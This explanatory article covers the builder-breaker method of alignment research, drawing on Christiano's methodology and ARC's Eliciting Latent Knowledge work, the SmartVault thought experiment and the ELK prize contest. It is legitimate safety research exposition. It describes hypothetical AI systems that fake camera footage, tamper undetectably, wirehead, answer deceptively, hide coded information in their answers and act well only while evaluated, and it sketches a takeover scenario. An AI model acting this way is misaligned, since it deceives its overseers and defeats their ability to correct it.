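# The builder-breaker method: testing AI alignment proposals by searching for counterexamples

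## What is the builder-breaker method, and where did it come from?

The builder-breaker method is a way of doing AI alignment research on paper. One side proposes a scheme for making an AI system safe, and the other looks for a case where it fails. Suppose a builder proposes training a system to pick whichever plan leads to the camera footage that human judges like best. The breaker replies that a capable enough system could pick a plan that takes over the cameras and shows the judges fake footage, which they would prefer to footage of anything that could really happen. If nobody can repair the scheme, the researchers drop it without having spent money on training a system.

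The example comes from Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021). Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on theory. Understanding why the objection is serious requires some knowledge of how developers train such systems.

### Training, feedback and misalignment

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings. Developers set these using gradient descent, an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's score on some measure. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington policy institute, describes two broad stages of training. Models first learn to imitate patterns in enormous datasets of human language and behaviour, including cheating and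 deception. Developers then use feedback and reward signals to push the models towards outputs that seem more helpful. When the feedback comes from people, they rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The ratings reflect what looks good to people, which usually but not always matches what is good.

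CSIS defines an AI system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. The divergence can be trivial, as when a model advises someone to walk to a car wash, or it can be a lie that helps the model towards some further goal. Christiano, by contrast, defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what people want it to do, in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. Under that definition, an honest mistake presumably would not count as misalignment.

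Christiano's method has an even narrower target, which he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. His 2021 post described this as a strange and extreme failure, and commenters objected that it was the expected result of any naive training scheme. Christiano changed the wording but kept the idea. He compared the failure to a computer that starts sending its owner's keystrokes to a remote server after unzipping a malicious file. Careless programming may well lead to that, but it is so far from what anyone wanted that a programmer can hope to rule it out completely. He thought few failures have that property.

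In the counterexample to human feedback, the system includes a model that predicts what the cameras will show after a given course of action, and this model captures the world better than the people judging the footage do. Some courses of action gain enough influence to corrupt the cameras, in ways that are obvious from the model's internal representation but invisible to a human viewer. Faked footage can look better than any achievable future, so a search for the best-rated plan, working as designed, selects one that covertly gathers resources and fakes the result. Christiano thought this kind of thing was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain and perhaps a long way off. He still rejected the scheme, because the story was consistent with everything he knew about the real world.

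### Why not just try it out?

Most engineering questions are best answered by building the thing and watching what happens, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) did not yet exist. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023), a teaching text that uses the same two roles, points out that young scientists develop judgement by testing their ideas against reality, and that this feedback is mostly missing for AGI. Tests on weaker systems may not provide it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worried that a strategy that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, for instance because it relies on people being able to outsmart the machine. Clear warnings might come only when the danger was close, leaving too little time to develop a replacement.

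A failed trial might also be impossible to undo. Christiano described to Filan a world in which ten billion humans live alongside a hundred billion AI systems that do most of the work. If those systems' goals conflict with people's, people can't simply dismiss them, because nothing else does the work as efficiently and the systems may by then control the machinery for replacing them.

Part of this is out of date. Developers in 2026 have far more to observe than they did in 2021, including AI agents that misbehave. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano argues that only scale separates a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face for reward from one that would try to take over the US government. But he also gives a reason to distrust the observations, which is that current systems are aware that developers are evaluating them. Penalising bad behaviour in training may produce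 a system that behaves well or one that is just better at avoiding the penalty, and it is hard to distinguish the two with a behavioural test. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so by his numbers theoretical work of this kind is a backup plan.

### From a habit to two named roles

In the 2021 post, Christiano described his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a "failure story", a plausible account of how that training method leads to a badly misaligned system. Each failure suggests the next proposal. For example, if human judges miss the danger in a plan, developers might train AI assistants to point out consequences the judges overlooked, an approach known as iterated amplification. Christiano's failure story for this approach begins with a model that has learned, from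 a lot of video, a picture of the physical world that also covers events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. The search that found this picture is too big to split into pieces that an assistant could handle, so the assistants cannot tell the judges what the picture implies. Developers can discard the model and fall behind competitors who keep theirs, or they can trust it and face the problem of hacked cameras again.

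Christiano, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science, compared the method to that field's common practice of judging an algorithm by the input on which it does worst. He admitted that the parallel is loose, because a theorist can specify a bad input completely and nobody can do that for a story about the world. He found a closer precedent in the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret. They gradually turned those stories into exact definitions such as semantic security, which requires, roughly, that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no usable information about its contents.

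ARC named the two halves of the method in December 2021, in its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. Christiano and colleagues presented their research as a game between two players. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker looks for a situation in which it fails. The same three people wrote both parts, working through several rounds with the example of an imaginary vault containing a diamond. In the report, the failure story became a counterexample, meaning a described case, consistent with what researchers know, in which a scheme does what its proposer says but the outcome is bad.

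### The case for the worst case

Under the worst-case standard, one plausible failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a scheme. Christiano also rejects any scheme that is not competitive, meaning one that needs far more resources than the unsafe method it replaces. Without that condition, a proposal never to build advanced AI would pass. He conceded that the bar is very high and may be impossible to clear, but gave three reasons why aiming for it could make research easier.

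The first is speed, because thinking of a single story about how an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how the algorithm would behave in practice. The Alignment Research Center still gives this as the benefit of its approach on its website, where it explains that researchers can consider many ideas quickly and rule out most of them without implementing them.

Researchers can also spend much of their time on simple or extreme cases, because a scheme that has to work in every case has to work in these too. The ELK report, for example, assumes a model that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by probabilities, though its authors expect real models to be much messier. Many people doubt that findings about such simplified models apply to real ones. Christiano replied that he had seen no alignment scheme that needs complexity to work, so a scheme that fails on simple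 reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too. His judgement was based on the schemes people had thought of by 2021, and ARC itself concedes that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

The remaining reason is that the method relies less on forecasts. Most alignment techniques depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. A researcher who has worked through a very wide range of failure cases has less need to guess which of them will occur, or how soon. Christiano's own record is some evidence that such guesses can succeed, however. In 2026 he reread his 2016 best guess at what transformative AI would look like and thought it described the present well.

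Rejecting a scheme for any of these reasons means only that developers cannot count on it in every plausible situation. The scheme might still work if someone used it, and developers still train models with human feedback.

### Two acceptable end points

Christiano described two outcomes that would count as success, the better of which is a precisely specified algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. He thought researchers should then implement it and see how it works. At that point he expected to have convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, but not a proof of safety, so the result would depend on how well the breakers could imagine failures. He also expected the practical work that followed to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that appears to work in this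 sense.

The other outcome is a general account of why alignment may be impossible. If every known scheme fails and the researcher can't think of a new one, they try to merge the separate failure stories into one. Even partial success would identify simple situations in which egregious misalignment looks inevitable, and might show which extra assumptions about the world a working scheme would need. Christiano hoped to reach one outcome or the other because he thought people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they can't. He acknowledged a weakness in this comparison, which is that problems in those fields are stated exactly and this one isn't, starting with what makes a story "plausible".

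"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" expressed optimism about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

### Demski's cooperative reading

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a September 2022 essay by Abram Demski, treats the method as a cooperative game, even though one side wins each round. Both players want a robust plan for avoiding catastrophe, and both are mapping the same space of proposals. They divide the work by each taking primary responsibility for avoiding one kind of error, false positives or false negatives. Demski does not say which player takes which, but the natural reading is that the breaker guards against accepting an unsafe proposal and the builder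 against rejecting a good one.

A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that eliminates as many similar proposals as possible, whereas one who only wanted to win could settle for any flaw. A narrow technical objection is therefore encouraging for the builder, because a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have offered a broader one. The builder tries to construct an argument with few assumptions, all explicit and as plausible as possible, since every assumption is one more way for the plan to fail. Demski would also let the players relax the worst-case standard. A builder may argue only that a scheme is probably safe, but then has to state the assumptions that make a given counterexample improbable.

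Demski also warns against mistaking a breaker's objection for a forecast. For example, alignment researchers argue that rewards cannot rule out a system that "wireheads", or seizes control of the reward signal itself, because the feedback fits that system as well as it fits the one the designers wanted. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research could easily mistake this for the stronger prediction that AI systems trained on rewards will wirehead.

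Demski remarks that the method is, to an extent, just the ordinary method of philosophy, especially analytic philosophy, and that other fields of research follow the same pattern. For example, one philosopher proposes a definition of knowledge, a colleague describes a case that meets the definition but plainly isn't knowledge, and the first philosopher revises the definition. Demski found the ELK report's explicit write-up of the method useful. Philosophers can usually decide by reflection whether a case fits a concept, but reflection may give the wrong answer about whether a neural network could turn out the way a breaker describes, because that is partly a question of fact about machines.

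### Who uses it now

The method is still used mainly at ARC. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) calls ARC's approach "builder-breaker" and gives experiments a supporting role, mostly to generate and probe theoretical ideas. ARC's work has since become more specialised. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, its researchers hope to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by analysing the model's internal workings, without waiting for a catastrophe to appear in sampled outputs. One of their working rules is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, which is much like the breaker's caution. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, now believes that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, which he says he underrated in 2016. He would still put a bit of effort into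 the most promising fundamentally new methods.

Outside ARC, people mostly use the game for teaching. MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment research, described builder/breaker methodology as part of its curriculum in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023). *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, one participant's record of the programme, describes an exercise for groups of two or three. One person listed as many alignment proposals as possible in a shared document, the others tried to break them in notes underneath, and the proposer patched the holes. In the fifth week, the groups repeated the exercise and looked for failures that recurred across proposals. Wentworth regards these failures as the core problems. The participant found that playing quickly requires knowing the proposals and their weaknesses beforehand.

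Objections in the 2023 teaching exercise can be far from Christiano's original target. Its sample proposal is to build an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and so has no reason to act against anyone. The sample objection is that a rival laboratory could build a dangerous agent six months later, and nothing in the proposal would stop it, even if the oracle itself behaved as intended. The builder then revises the plan so that the oracle warns of such projects and advises on how to talk people out of them. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (November 2025) recommends that newcomers play the builder-breaker game five or ten times as often as they otherwise would, and begin with complete proposals. It warns that those who practise only on components won't learn about "shell games", in which a plan seems to work because its hard part is always in some other component.

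## How does the game run in practice?

Christiano and colleagues use one imaginary problem for nearly all of the ELK report's rounds, so that each new proposal answers the objection that defeated the last. In this problem, an AI system protects a diamond in the SmartVault, a building with a large array of sensors and mechanical devices. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the devices well enough to stop a skilled robber, so the AI operates them instead.

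The central part of this system is the predictor, a neural network that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A search procedure then looks for the action sequence whose predicted footage people would rate best, which exposes the vault to the same problem as Christiano's hacked cameras. People can follow simple sequences, such as shutting a door, but they can judge more intricate ones only by how the room looks on camera, so they would rate a sequence that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal as highly as one that stops the robber.

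More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues don't object to them, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool all the cameras at once. They also dislike the idea of an owner continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI, and would rather ask the AI what happened. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has interfered with it, something inside the predictor presumably represents the interference. They therefore attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A "no" is reason enough to reject the plan, even if the owner doesn't understand how the tampering worked, but it is difficult to train the reporter to say "no" when the diamond is gone.

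### Two models of one room

To argue about what a reporter would learn, the players need some picture of what goes on inside the predictor. The breaker supposes that it contains a Bayes net. This is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others. The nodes that point to a given node are its parents, and each node comes with a rule that gives the probability of its values once the parents' values are known. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

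P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In a tiny net, "a robber gets in" might point to "the diamond is in the room", which might point to "the camera shows a diamond". Making up a random scenario is easy, since one can start with the causes at the top and work down to their effects. Inference works backward from the footage to its likely causes, and it can take an enormous amount of computation because there may be a huge number of explanations to weigh.

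The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and for the planned actions, infers the rest, and reads off the second part of the video. In this story, the people who label the training data also have a Bayes net, but with different nodes. They see the whole video and the actions, infer what probably happened, and answer each question using the relevant nodes in their own net.

The builder wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and then finds the human value that matches its coordinates.

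The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, and computes what a person would conclude from seeing them. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v(z) the footage it predicts and a the actions. The direct translator computes some function T(z), while the human simulator computes H(v(z), a). When the footage clearly shows what happened, the two give the same answer. When a robber has taken the diamond and left no visible trace, T gives "the diamond is gone" and H gives "the diamond is safe". With a human simulator attached, the search again favours plans that fool the camera.

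### The order of play

A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the predictor and the humans might work in which the strategy could fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
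5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for an inconsistency, or by showing that training would find the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, play returns to step 2 and the breaker needs a new counterexample. If the breaker wins, play returns to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, Christiano and colleagues often go back to step 3 first so the builder can revise the desired reporter, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad one.

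The players leave most details unspecified. The breaker first attacks a whole category of strategies, and the builder fills in specifics only if some of the category survives. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof, believing they could formalize it if asked. If a counterexample turned out to be hard to state precisely, that would be a sign that they had relied too heavily on their intuitions. They also restrict the breaker to cases where the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong and the model has knowledge that contradicts it.

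### Opening round: train on easy questions

The builder first proposes what most engineers would try. A weak AI runs the vault, so that people can understand everything it does, and the reporter is trained on their answers. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways obvious to anyone watching. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. This seems plausible at first because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and reading off the result may be the most natural way to answer.

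The breaker replies with the two Bayes nets as the test case and the human simulator as the bad reporter. Training might not distinguish between the two reporters. Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 training videos in which people can check what happened, and another 100 outside the training set in which the vault's AI has hidden its tampering perfectly.

| Reporter (invented figures) | Errors on 10,000 checkable training videos | Errors on 100 videos with hidden tampering |
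|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 | 0 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 100 |

Gradient descent uses only the middle column, where both reporters have zero training loss. Adding the other 100 videos to the training set would favour the human simulator. The labellers would see a diamond and write "safe", so the direct translator would be marked wrong on 100 of 10,100 videos, or about 1%, and the human simulator on none. Labelling mistakes have the same effect. If the labellers misjudged three of the original 10,000 videos, a reporter that reproduced their mistakes would have a lower training loss than one that told the truth.

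Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside. They see several ways to reduce them, such as training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, or rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly. Even with perfect labels, the tie in the middle column would remain. The breaker has shown only that nothing in the builder's strategy prevents training from producing the human simulator, but the worst-case standard requires no more than that.

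### Three attempts at better data

In the opening round, the people who labeled the videos knew only what they could learn from the footage and the actions. The builder now looks for labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right.

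The breaker responds with a better human simulator. A person could still think of the operator's trick, so a reporter could imitate an ideal observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. Perfect inference of this kind takes too much computation, but the reporter only has to do as well as it can. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor missed it too, and in those cases the direct translator also fails. The difference between this reporter and the direct translator appears after training, when the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that neither humans nor the ideal observer know.

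If the problem is that people don't know enough, the builder can try to teach them. AI assistants could run experiments, check arguments and explain the results, so that the operator's understanding keeps up with the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science". The assistants might be misaligned too, but for this round they assume that methods such as iterated amplification work perfectly and produce honest helpers. Imitating an unaided human then fails in training, because operators with assistants can devise tricks that rely on the new knowledge.

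The breaker replies that the predictor got its knowledge through gradient descent, and nobody has shown that people could be taught the same knowledge with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take much less compute than training a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. Since the builder's scheme has to be competitive, the assistants get only limited resources, and the predictor may know things that they can't teach within that limit. The human simulator then imitates the best-informed human that those resources can produce, and still misses some tampering. A builder could win this round by showing that people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues allow that such an argument might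 exist, but didn't see how to make it.

In the last of these attempts, the builder stops relying on explanation and uses gradient descent to improve the human Bayes net. Under a speculative approach called imitative generalisation, a computer searches through possible changes to the net for the one that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. People then adopt the changed net and use it to operate the vault and label the videos. If the search is as efficient as ordinary training, the approach no longer needs more computation than ordinary training does.

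The counterexample to this is ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. The builder assumed that the improved net would keep familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" while adding new ones about things like transistors, but the net that predicts best might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still have no idea how to label a video for whether the diamond was in the room.

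Christiano and colleagues worry more about internal reasoning that a person wouldn't recognise as concepts at all than about a machine that models only atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. The second mismatch is easier to imagine, but they doubt that anything so tidy will occur. In 2021 they could already point to large language models, in which researchers recognised some of the structure but couldn't make sense of much of the rest. They didn't regard the mismatch as proof that the task was hopeless. If aliens handed us the program that simulates our universe, they suggest, we might work out which parts of it corresponded to tables and people much faster than we could have written it. But they couldn't describe how to recognise the right correspondence in every case, and without that the builder has no way to train for it.

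### Penalising the wrong reporter

By this point the human simulator had absorbed every improvement in the labels, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data wouldn't be enough. The builder's next idea is to look inside the reporter and add a penalty, called a regulariser, for some feature that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks. Training then minimises

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

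where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the first term is the same for both, and training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty.

A natural proposal is to penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a human's entire model of the world, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The breaker points out that the predictor can grow while the human model stays the same size. As the predictor grows, the definitions may get longer, until the direct translator is more complex than the human simulator.

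Christiano and colleagues worked this one out in unusual detail using the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Here, the predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only the total number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of a few kinds of object that flicker, sit still or glide across the grid. The direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, whose length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the complexity penalty selects the wrong reporter, the human simulator.

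Computation time looks more promising. To answer any question, the human simulator has to run inference in the human model, whereas the direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. A bigger predictor does more of this inference, so the direct translator's advantage might last. The breaker replies that inference in the human model may not be very hard for the questions that come up in training. Some questions are hard, such as what an encrypted message says, but the direct translator couldn't answer those either, so they don't favor it over the human simulator. This is the breaker's least secure win, because Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of training questions would make honesty take less computation. They left the idea open for further research.

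The third penalty depends on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the footage last, and it seems suspicious for a reporter to need that result before answering. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator also needs the predictor to compute the rip, because what a viewer will believe depends on it. Penalising the reporter for relying on late results, and for its own computing time, should therefore favour the direct translator.

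To defeat this, the breaker imagines a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and then steals it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict with certainty that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is. If that shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter then answers "safe" even when the diamond has been stolen undetected, which is the case the owner cares about.

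Every penalty failed against some counterexample, but Christiano and colleagues were still fairly hopeful. At first they thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective at all that prefers the direct translator. Several of their techniques now seemed to handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental obstacle rather than many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

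### Outsiders take the builder's side

Readers soon proposed strategies, and Christiano answered several of them in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One was to install extra sensors that the predictor never trains on and show their readings only to the people writing the labels. Christiano replied that a reporter could learn to guess those readings too, and then answer as a person who had seen all of them would.

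Another suggestion was to ask a second AI for an experiment that would expose any tampering. But the experiment might itself tamper, and so produce alarming evidence in a room where nothing was wrong. Counting steps could help tell the two cases apart if exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than staging new tampering. Christiano's counterexample is a system that can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes N steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps can then be exposed in ten, but tampering that took 2,100 steps needs 200, more than the hundred or so needed to stage something in an untouched room. Judged by step count, the most heavily tampered room would therefore seem the safest. Christiano claimed only that such cases are possible and did not estimate how likely they are.

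In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the exercise into a contest. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample published so far. An entrant only had to force the breaker to add something new to the test case, not solve ELK. ARC listed nine features that a breaker could already assume, including that the predictor's Bayes net is far larger than the human one and that some tampering leaves no trace that any later action could reveal. It also gave breakers a general tip, to imagine a model that does exactly what its training rewards and nothing else.

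The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals in the first round of its ELK contest and gave $70,000 to eight people, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

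One family of entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. If the diamond is safe in one world and a hacked camera hides its theft in another, only the direct translator distinguishes them. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the many stories that a person would find consistent with the footage, then answers according to that story. Its answers vary widely but have no connection with what happened to the diamond. ARC decided that its existing counterexamples already covered this, so the best entries of this kind received honourable mentions.

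A more popular idea, which won prizes, was to reward answers that help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be little help. But a reporter could still pass it information in code by choosing its answers to questions the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Entrants could exclude questions as irrelevant as that one, but not the question of whether anyone had tampered with the camera, which the footage may also leave unsettled.

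The continuity family came from Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round. In a series of robberies, thieves raise a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames of the video and nobody watching can notice. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the direct translator gives almost identical answers about them. The human simulator answers that the diamond is missing in the first nine robberies, then that it is still there in the tenth. Penalizing reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed should therefore count against the human simulator.

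It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the distance between two internal states of the predictor, but the breaker can suppose a predictor for which that distance means very little. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but may make it describe a very different world. A direct translator would then have to change its answers abruptly, and a human simulator could easily be smoother. ARC looked for a definition of continuity that would avoid this problem and didn't find one.

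Most entries explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already considered, although several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Its largest award was $20,000, well below the $50,000 it had offered for a promising idea that it hadn't thought of or that took a new idea to break. The convergence could mean that there are only a few natural approaches and that three people had found most of them in advance. But the entrants had all started from the same report and the same list of counterexamples, and ARC had told them that it expected better data alone to fail, so some of the convergence may have come from the instructions.

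## What counts as a valid counterexample?

A valid counterexample describes something that could happen, as far as anyone knows, even if it is unlikely. It must be detailed enough that the players could make it exact if pressed. It must also end in a clearly bad outcome and involve a system capable enough to be worth worrying about. Most of the argument has been over how far-fetched a counterexample may be.

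### The basic tests

Christiano checks that a story is consistent with known facts by adding detail to it. In the hacked-camera story from *My research methodology*, the breaker could say that the AI is designing a new computing cluster and sets some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands. The AI then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who corrupts the benchmarks developers use to measure the cluster. If a detail contradicts something people know about computers, the breaker has to change or abandon the story.

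If it is unclear whether a counterexample would work, it still counts as valid. In its replies to early ELK proposals, the Alignment Research Center described an AI that secretly builds an army of tiny machines, which replace everything in the room with fakes. If an investigator cracks an egg, the machines make the cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. This only works if people watching the AI see nothing suspicious while it builds the machines. ARC didn't show that they would miss the construction, and left the builder to prove that they would be certain to notice it.

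The breaker can leave out most details of the world. Christiano and colleagues give the example of who is president in 2024, which has no plausible bearing on whether a training strategy works. But the breaker must be able to fill in any detail that does have a bearing when asked. Sometimes this is easy. When the breaker argued that people couldn't feasibly learn everything the predictor knows, the builder could ask whether they might learn a particular fact by running a particular experiment. Christiano and colleagues admitted they didn't see how to catch out a breaker who answered "no" every time. Such a story survives because nobody knows enough to refute it, which is weaker support than the worked calculation they gave for the Game of Life.

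Christiano also rejects a story that depends on the model being too weak. An alignment scheme doesn't have to work for systems that can't speak a natural language or roughly understand what people want. The breaker may imagine a very simple mind, but it must be very capable. Christiano and colleagues set aside arbitrary glitches too, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expected ordinary regularisation to remove them.

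### When the model knows better

In ELK, the bad outcome is a bad answer, and people can argue about whether an answer is bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the breaker to show three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- **The answer is clearly wrong.** The question is usually about something concrete that people easily understand, and the case is a typical one.
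- **The model knows the answer is wrong.** The best sign is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while reporting that the event didn't happen.

A robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a convincing fake gives the breaker all three, but one who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years doesn't, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that was theft.

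Christiano and colleagues call this restricted problem "narrow" ELK. Under it, they would never accept a counterexample in which people blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. The people's idea of miasma is too vague for most answers about it to be clearly right or wrong. A breaker can sometimes avoid a borderline question by asking why things look the way they do. If someone secretly replaces a chair piece by piece with identical parts, it is debatable whether it is still the same chair, but the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is plainly false.

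The condition about knowledge is the least exact, because Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows. They offer informal signs, such as that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question and that this tracking improves the model's score. A builder may agree that every sign is present and still argue that the model didn't really know the fact, and then people have to use their own judgement. Christiano and colleagues thought that all the approaches available in 2021 failed too clearly for the definition to matter, and that reaching a real dispute about it would be progress.

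### Safe but too expensive

A breaker can also defeat a perfectly safe scheme by showing that it isn't competitive. If an unsafe method is much more efficient, someone may use that instead, and the safe scheme won't prevent the harm. In ELK, the model with a reporter has to predict about as well as the original model, run in about the same time and need about as much computation to train. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the original model needs.

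According to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on the different reasons for assuming the worst, researchers usually ask for competitive schemes because a scheme that works without coordination also works with it, and the reverse isn't true. They usually aren't assuming that the world will fail completely to coordinate on AI.

A counterexample based on cost is harder to settle on paper than one based on deception. Christiano expected that an argument might show only that safe training costs more by some bounded factor. Whether that factor is 1.01 or 101 matters a great deal, and he thought researchers would have to measure it.

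### A story that contradicted itself

Christiano's most exotic story attacks imitative generalisation, which favours models of the world that people find plausible and that let them predict the data. In rough symbols, it looks for the model with the highest value of

log P(model) + log P(data | model)

In the story, the AI learns physics in terms of atoms and predicts everything else, including human behaviour, by simulating the atoms. The computer that stores its training videos is part of the simulated world, so the AI can predict a video by reading its bits off the simulated computer. It never needs a concept of a diamond or a person.

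Suppose someone adds to the model a dictionary of which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. The extra claims lower the first term. The second term doesn't change, because the model already predicted the video. If the dictionary takes 1,000 bits to write down (an invented figure), the total falls by 1,000 bits, so the search discards the dictionary. People end up with a model that predicts every pixel but doesn't show whether the diamond is in the room.

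Christiano inspected the story and found that it was impossible. The AI reads its data off the simulated computer, so the simulation has to include the computer. But a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains itself. It would have to keep track of every one of its own atoms, and everything else in the room, using only those atoms.

Christiano then revised the story. The AI has to model some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than people's, or alien to them. A dictionary would still use resources without improving predictions, so the search would still discard it. He acknowledged that more contradictions might turn up, but he now thought the failure could probably happen, and he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm. The ELK report's ontology mismatch is much the same problem.

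One commenter doubted that the story ended in egregious misalignment. People would presumably notice that they could learn nothing from the model about the things they cared about, and would have the AI search for another rather than use this one to choose plans. This is a good objection to the story as Christiano told it, because that story ends with a useless model, not a deceptive one. The breaker's best reply is probably that rejecting the model would make the scheme uncompetitive.

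### Do unrealistic minds count?

Christiano and colleagues didn't expect trained networks to reason by running inference on one big Bayes net, so a builder might dismiss most of their counterexamples as being about a machine no one will ever train.

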